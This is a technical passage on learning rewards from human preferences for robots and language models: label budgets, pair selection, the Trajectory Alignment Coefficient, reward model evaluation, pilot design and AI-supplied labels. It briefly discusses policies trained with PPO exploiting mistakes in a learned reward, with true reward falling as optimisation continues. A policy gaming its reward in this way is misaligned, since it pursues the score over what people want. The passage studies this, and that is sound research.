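Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. At the illustrative 13 seconds per preference, 500 labels take 1.8 hours. Halving the error would bring the total to 7.2 hours, and halving it again would bring it to 29 hours.

This rate assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, that they all have the same preferences, and that the features include everything they care about. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of the rate for agents that see only part of their surroundings. This version includes an extra error term from the agent's imperfect model of how those surroundings change. More labels don't remove that error, so past some point improving the model would help more than collecting more labels.

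The formula is more useful for ratios than for setting a budget. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the internal representation of one mid-sized language model, while Tung and colleagues used four or five for their robots. Under the formula, going from four features to 4,096 would multiply the labels needed by 1,024, from six preferences to more than 6,000. But neural networks have learned simulated movements from several hundred preferences, so counting every feature or network weight greatly overstates how many labels are needed.

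*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound that doesn't need a weighted sum. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner chooses among $N$ possible reward functions. With probability $1-\delta$, the average squared error in the predicted reward gap, over the pairs that people labelled, is at most

$$\frac{4e^2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

(The paper prints $2e$, but its proof requires the square of that constant, $4e^2$.) With a million possible functions and $\delta = 0.05$, the typical error is at most 0.70 after 1,000 labels and 0.35 after 4,000. These limits are too loose to plan with, but they follow the same pattern, in which halving the limit takes four times as many labels.

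Unreliable annotators also raise the number of labels needed. In the noise model where $\beta$ multiplies the returns, the information in an answer about two nearly equal clips is proportional to $\beta^2$, so an annotator with half the $\beta$ would have to give four times as many answers to provide the same information.

### Which pairs people compare

If one feature differs by $\Delta$ between two clips and the annotator picks the first clip with probability $p$, her answer gives information about that feature's weight in proportion to

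$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

It takes about 25 answers at $p = 0.99$ to match one answer at $p = 0.5$. But the clips also have to differ, because $\Delta$ is zero for identical ones. The most informative pairs are therefore trade-offs. For example, the arm might stay far from the laptop but tilt the mug in one clip, and move close to the laptop but keep the mug upright in the other.

A serious mistake can remain even after people label many pairs, if they are the wrong pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this with an abstract example, which the table restates for a robot.

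| Clip | Collides | Moves smoothly | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | -0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | -1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Suppose 999 of 1,000 comparisons are between A and B, and one is between B and C. A and B both contain a collision, so the 999 answers concern only smoothness. The reward model learns about collisions only from the last answer, and under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring B despite its collision. If she does, the policy is likely to choose A or B instead of D. The paper shows that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of A with B are added.

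The paper's remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each option by the lowest value that is plausible given the labels. One answer leaves the penalty for a collision very uncertain, so A and B get low scores and the policy avoids them. A project can also ask labellers more questions about collisions.

How the comparisons connect the clips also matters. Suppose 11 clips of similar quality receive 200 labels in total. If labellers compare each clip 20 times with the next one in a chain, the estimated gap between the first clip and the last has a standard error of 1.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, because the errors of all ten links add up. If they instead compare ten of the clips 20 times each with the eleventh, at most two links separate any pair, and the standard error of any gap is at most 0.63. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a more general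 bound on how many pairs a reward model orders correctly, and this bound weakens as the comparisons become less connected.

Online training can create the worst case if annotators only compare clips from the same round, because no label then directly shows whether a good clip from round one beats a poor clip from round ten. A neural network can infer some of these missing comparisons when the clips look alike, but including a few pairs from different rounds is safer.

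### Measured curves

Researchers rarely vary the number of labels while keeping everything else the same. Tian and colleagues measured one of the clearest curves of success against number of rankings, for RAPL on the simulated arm. At 21 seconds per ranking, the success rate rose by 89 percentage points per hour of labelling between 25 and 50 rankings, by 24 between 50 and 100, and by 17 between 100 and 150.

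By then the policy roughly matched one trained on the true reward, so it had little room to improve. More labels can't fix failures caused by the training algorithm or the task.

Performance sometimes doesn't improve until enough labels have been collected. On the real robot arm, 20 rankings gave the direct reward model no improvement on average, but 60 nearly doubled the success rate. The size of that increase is uncertain because there were so few trials. A pilot with only 20 rankings would have made the method look ineffective.

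Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best label format can depend on how many labels are collected. When Metz and colleagues cut the number of labels, results worsened more with ratings than with comparisons. When Pukdee and colleagues added labels, picking the best of many options lost its advantage over picking the better of two. The format that works best in a small pilot may not be best at full scale, but many recent papers test only one number of labels. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, gave every method the same number on each task, so their results can't show how many labels R4 needs.

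### When better accuracy doesn't help the policy

A project without a true reward can still measure how well a reward model agrees with people. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, which applies a version of Kendall's tau to a set of human comparisons:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

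$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward model and the person order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order differently. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward model ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person ties. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the model and the person order 75 the same way and 15 differently, and only the person ties the other ten. TAC is then $60/\sqrt{90 \times 100}$, or 0.63. Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy gives 0.6.

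Kharyal and colleagues used the same coefficient to compare learned rewards with the true reward. Each cell below gives the TAC and then the final policy's return.

| Method | Walker, walking | Cheetah, running | Humanoid, standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.47 / 246 | 0.88 / 464 | 0.35 / 30 |
| SURF | 0.54 / 367 | 0.84 / 496 | 0.16 / 5 |
| QPA | 0.65 / 627 | 0.81 / 502 | 0.15 / 6 |
| White and colleagues' method | 0.26 / 77 | 0.02 / 111 | -0.01 / 5 |
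| R4 | 0.72 / 737 | 0.60 / 748 | 0.63 / 537 |

On the walker, a higher TAC always went with a higher return, but among the four methods with reasonable scores on the cheetah, a higher TAC always went with a lower return. This may be partly because the methods ranked different trajectories, but a more accurate reward can also train a worse policy.

Training and test clips can both miss the behaviour that matters. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a strange movement that appears in one clip in 100. A test set of 200 random pairs contains about four such clips, so the error barely changes test accuracy. But if a policy picks the highest-scoring of 100 random clips, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the movement. Reinforcement learning tries far more behaviour than that and repeats whatever scores well.

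A reward can also rank trajectories correctly but be hard to learn from. An agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Adding a bonus for getting closer can help it learn faster, and one standard kind of bonus doesn't change which long-run behaviour is better. Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding this kind of bonus doesn't change TAC, provided that trajectories are infinitely long and have the same starting conditions. This is sensible if TAC is meant to measure whether a reward describes the right goal, but it means that TAC can't show whether a reward gives too little guidance. Similarly, in the block-pushing experiment, XIRL's steadily rising reward trained better policies than the true reward did.

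The third reason is the size of the gaps between returns. In a driving example from the same paper, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has -50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, which is better than staying parked. If the crash were worth -100, the average would be -1 and staying parked would be better. Both rewards put the three outcomes in the same order, so a test on single trajectories would score them equally. TAC can also compare mixtures of outcomes, which would show the difference, but this requires asking people whether a 10% chance of crashing is acceptable.

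### What a test set can predict

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts policy performance in language models. They trained ten reward models after reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible gain the policy kept:

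$$\frac{J - J_0}{J^* - J_0}.$$

Here $J_0$ is the average true reward before training, $J^*$ is the average after training on the true reward, and $J$ is the average after training on the copy. If $J_0 = 2$, $J^* = 6$ and $J = 5$, training on the copy achieves 75% of the gain from training on the true reward.

The policies were improved either with best-of-n sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, or with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was clearly useful, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies. PPO optimizes the score more strongly, which probably gives it more chances to exploit a mistake in the reward model.

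Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the learned reward were the true reward plus random noise, with both following normal distributions. They solved their equation numerically, but it has a simple exact form. At accuracy $a$, the share of any gain in the learned reward that is real is

$$\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big).$$

| Accuracy | Real share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
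| 70% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

In this model, true reward keeps rising as the policy is optimised, but more slowly than the learned reward. Some of the measured policies behaved this way. For others, true reward fell noticeably as optimisation continued, so random noise can't fully explain the results. However, the example with the clearest falls used a "true" reward that was itself trained on data with 15% of the labels reversed, so that reward may not resemble what people want.

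The make-up of the test set mattered too. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with performance on maths, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. The best test pairs matched middling replies with poor ones for best-of-n, but very good replies with middling ones for PPO. A robotics project that trains its policy hard should therefore test whether the reward model can tell very good behaviour from middling behaviour, and not just whether it can spot a fall.

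The team then asked whether to spend a fixed annotation budget for a test set on comparing two replies to each of many prompts or ranking several replies to each of fewer prompts. Sorting five replies takes about seven comparisons, so 700 comparisons could cover 700 prompts with two replies each or 100 prompts with five. The simulated annotators made mistakes, and the budget counted every comparison used in sorting. With best-of-n, more replies per prompt made accuracy a better predictor, but the benefit soon faded when the budget was small. With PPO, more replies gave no significant advantage. For robots, the nearest equivalent would be several attempts from the same starting position, which the team did not test.

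Human comparisons can also help people tune a reward by hand, without training a reward model. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had labelled 148 pairs of clips. Policies landed on the pad 63% of the time when practitioners saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of each attempt, and 20% of the time when they didn't. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people, but this method needs little labelling when the team already knows the relevant features.

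The same paper turns TAC into a training loss. For one preference, it is

$$1 - \tanh(\alpha\,G),$$

where $G$ is the predicted return of the preferred clip minus that of the other, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the loss changes. Like the rating loss that Luu and colleagues used, it never exceeds 2, which limits the damage from a single mislabelled pair. The new loss matched or beat the usual one on three simulated tasks. It may reduce the number of labels a project loses to mistakes, but it still rewards only correct ordering, so the problems with guidance remain.

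### Running a pilot

Published label counts transfer poorly between tasks, so a large project should measure its own curve. To choose between preferences and ratings, it could do the following:

1. Record clips that range from bad to good, and set aside a quarter of the trajectories for testing.
2. Have the same people label the remaining clips in both formats, with half of them starting with each. Time every answer after a short practice.
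3. Collect a test set of pairs from the reserved trajectories, with three answers per pair.
4. For each format, train reward models on 150, 300 and 600 labels, using a learning method that suits the format.
5. Train five policies at each budget, and have someone who doesn't know which format produced them judge whether they succeed.
6. Plot success against annotator hours, including training and any labels thrown away.

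If 10% of test labels are wrong, reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% will score about 74% and 82%. Taking the majority of three independent answers per pair cuts the label error rate to about 3%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for an accuracy near 80% is still about 5.5 points either way, and halving it takes 800 pairs.

Suppose a preference takes 15 seconds, a rating takes eight, and the policies turn out as follows. These numbers are invented.

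| Labels | Preferences: time | Preferences: success | Ratings: time | Ratings: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 38 min | 46% | 20 min | 42% |
| 300 | 75 min | 60% | 40 min | 56% |
| 600 | 150 min | 70% | 80 min | 66% |

Preferences score higher than ratings in every row, but ratings take less time to collect. In roughly the time it takes to collect 300 preferences, the project could collect 600 ratings and reach 66% instead of 60%. Over the last doubling in the number of labels, preferences gained 8 points per hour and ratings gained 15.

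The project can then estimate what further labels would bring. If the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, success follows

$$S = S_{\max} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Both formats fit this with $c$ at about 588, but the maximum is 94% for preferences and 90% for ratings. The next table gives the labels and time needed for higher targets.

| Target | Preferences | Ratings |
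|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 (1.3 h) | 384 (0.9 h) |
| 70% | 600 (2.5 h) | 864 (1.9 h) |
| 80% | 1,764 (7.4 h) | 3,457 (7.7 h) |
| 85% | 4,268 (18 h) | 13,830 (31 h) |

Ratings are cheaper for success rates up to nearly 80%, and preferences are cheaper beyond that. But the last two rows depend heavily on the estimated maximum. If ratings had reached 68% instead of 66% with 600 labels, their maximum, estimated from the last two points, would be 97%, and the crossover would disappear. The square-root rule also describes errors in the reward, and success may not follow it. A project should use the curve to decide whether to double its labels again, then measure success after doing so.

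Detecting a small gap between two policies takes many trials. If their success rates are near 60%, each policy needs about 530 trials for a six-point gap to equal two standard errors, and differences between training runs add uncertainty. A simulator can run that many trials and check them automatically, but a real robot usually can't.

The pilot uses 1,200 training labels, which take nearly four hours to collect, and the test set takes another 2.5 hours. A pilot of that size makes no sense for a project that expects to need 500 labels. That project could instead time 50 answers in each format, choose a format, and check the policy after each batch. An online project needs a separate run for each budget to get the curve. It can't train on the first 150 labels from a longer run, because the later labels describe behaviour that appeared only after the earlier ones.

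### Starting with one format and finishing with another

The invented results also suggest combining formats, since ratings gain more per hour at first but preferences eventually gain more overall. The project could collect 600 ratings in 80 minutes, then spend 50 minutes on 200 comparisons between clips in the top category. Together, these take 20 minutes less than collecting 600 preferences. White and colleagues proposed this order but didn't test it, so the pilot should include it as a third option. The project should switch to comparisons when an hour of them would add more than another hour of ratings would.

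Other combinations reuse the first stage for several users. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), the system first learns qualities such as step size and softness of movement from about 200 labelled clips. A user then watches the agent and asks for changes, such as smaller steps. The agent behaved as the user wanted after about ten rounds of this feedback, whereas the standard preference method needed hundreds of labels per task.

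As with SIRL, the saving grows with the number of users. Someone has to label the first 200 clips, and the agent has to adjust its policy between rounds, so collecting ten answers could still take a long time. The training clips were also synthetic, and the method can only adjust qualities that somebody has named.

### Labels from a model instead of a person

An AI model can supply some of the labels using almost no human time, as the vision-language model did in the study by Luu and colleagues. But such a model may fail on the same clips that people find difficult, which are often the most informative ones.

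Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, found this pattern with text. They had a large language model choose between pairs of summaries for which people had already recorded a preference and their confidence in it. The less confident people had been, the less often the model agreed with them. A reward model trained on AI labels also did worse on the pairs people had been less confident about.

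This suggests giving clear pairs to the model and close ones to people. Suppose 60% of 1,000 pairs are clear, and the model gets 97% of those right but only 65% of the close ones. If the model labels everything, about 16% of the labels are wrong. If people label the 400 close pairs with a 10% error rate, the total falls to about 6%, and they work for 1.4 hours instead of the 3.6 needed to label all 1,000. On the close pairs, an answer from the model carries 0.07 bits, compared with 0.53 from a person. Asking the model eight times wouldn't provide as much information as one answer from a person, because the model would probably repeat the same mistakes.

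The project team also has to identify close pairs before anyone labels them. Lin and colleagues found that the gap between two scores from a large existing reward model rose with human confidence, so a small gap is a useful sign that a pair is close. It will miss pairs that the model wrongly scores far apart, so people should also check a random sample of the pairs with large gaps.

Some pairs may not need a label. Lin and colleagues asked a language model for deliberately good and bad replies, and paired these with each other or with ordinary replies. Only the last quarter of their training pairs, which each contained two ordinary replies, needed an AI judge. They trained the reward model on the pairs in order from easiest to hardest. The table shows, for the smallest model tested, how often a different AI judge preferred the trained policy's replies to the original model's.

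| Task | Usual AI labelling | Easy pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | 86% | 93% |
| Summarisation | 80% | 88% |

Both methods used the same number of pairs, so the clear difference in results came from the choice and order of the pairs. But an AI model judged the results, and it may share some preferences with the model that supplied the labels. A robotics project could make easy pairs in a similar way by adding random actions to a competent policy, assuming this makes it worse. That assumption can fail when the random actions barely affect the task.

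With robot videos, unlike text, a vision-language model may also miss events it needs to judge, such as a brief collision or a finger touching the inside of a cup, and better judgment can't correct for that. Before relying on such a model, a project should compare its labels with people's on a few hundred clips, separately for each kind of failure that matters, because a model that agrees with people on 90% of clips overall could still disagree with them on most of the collisions.
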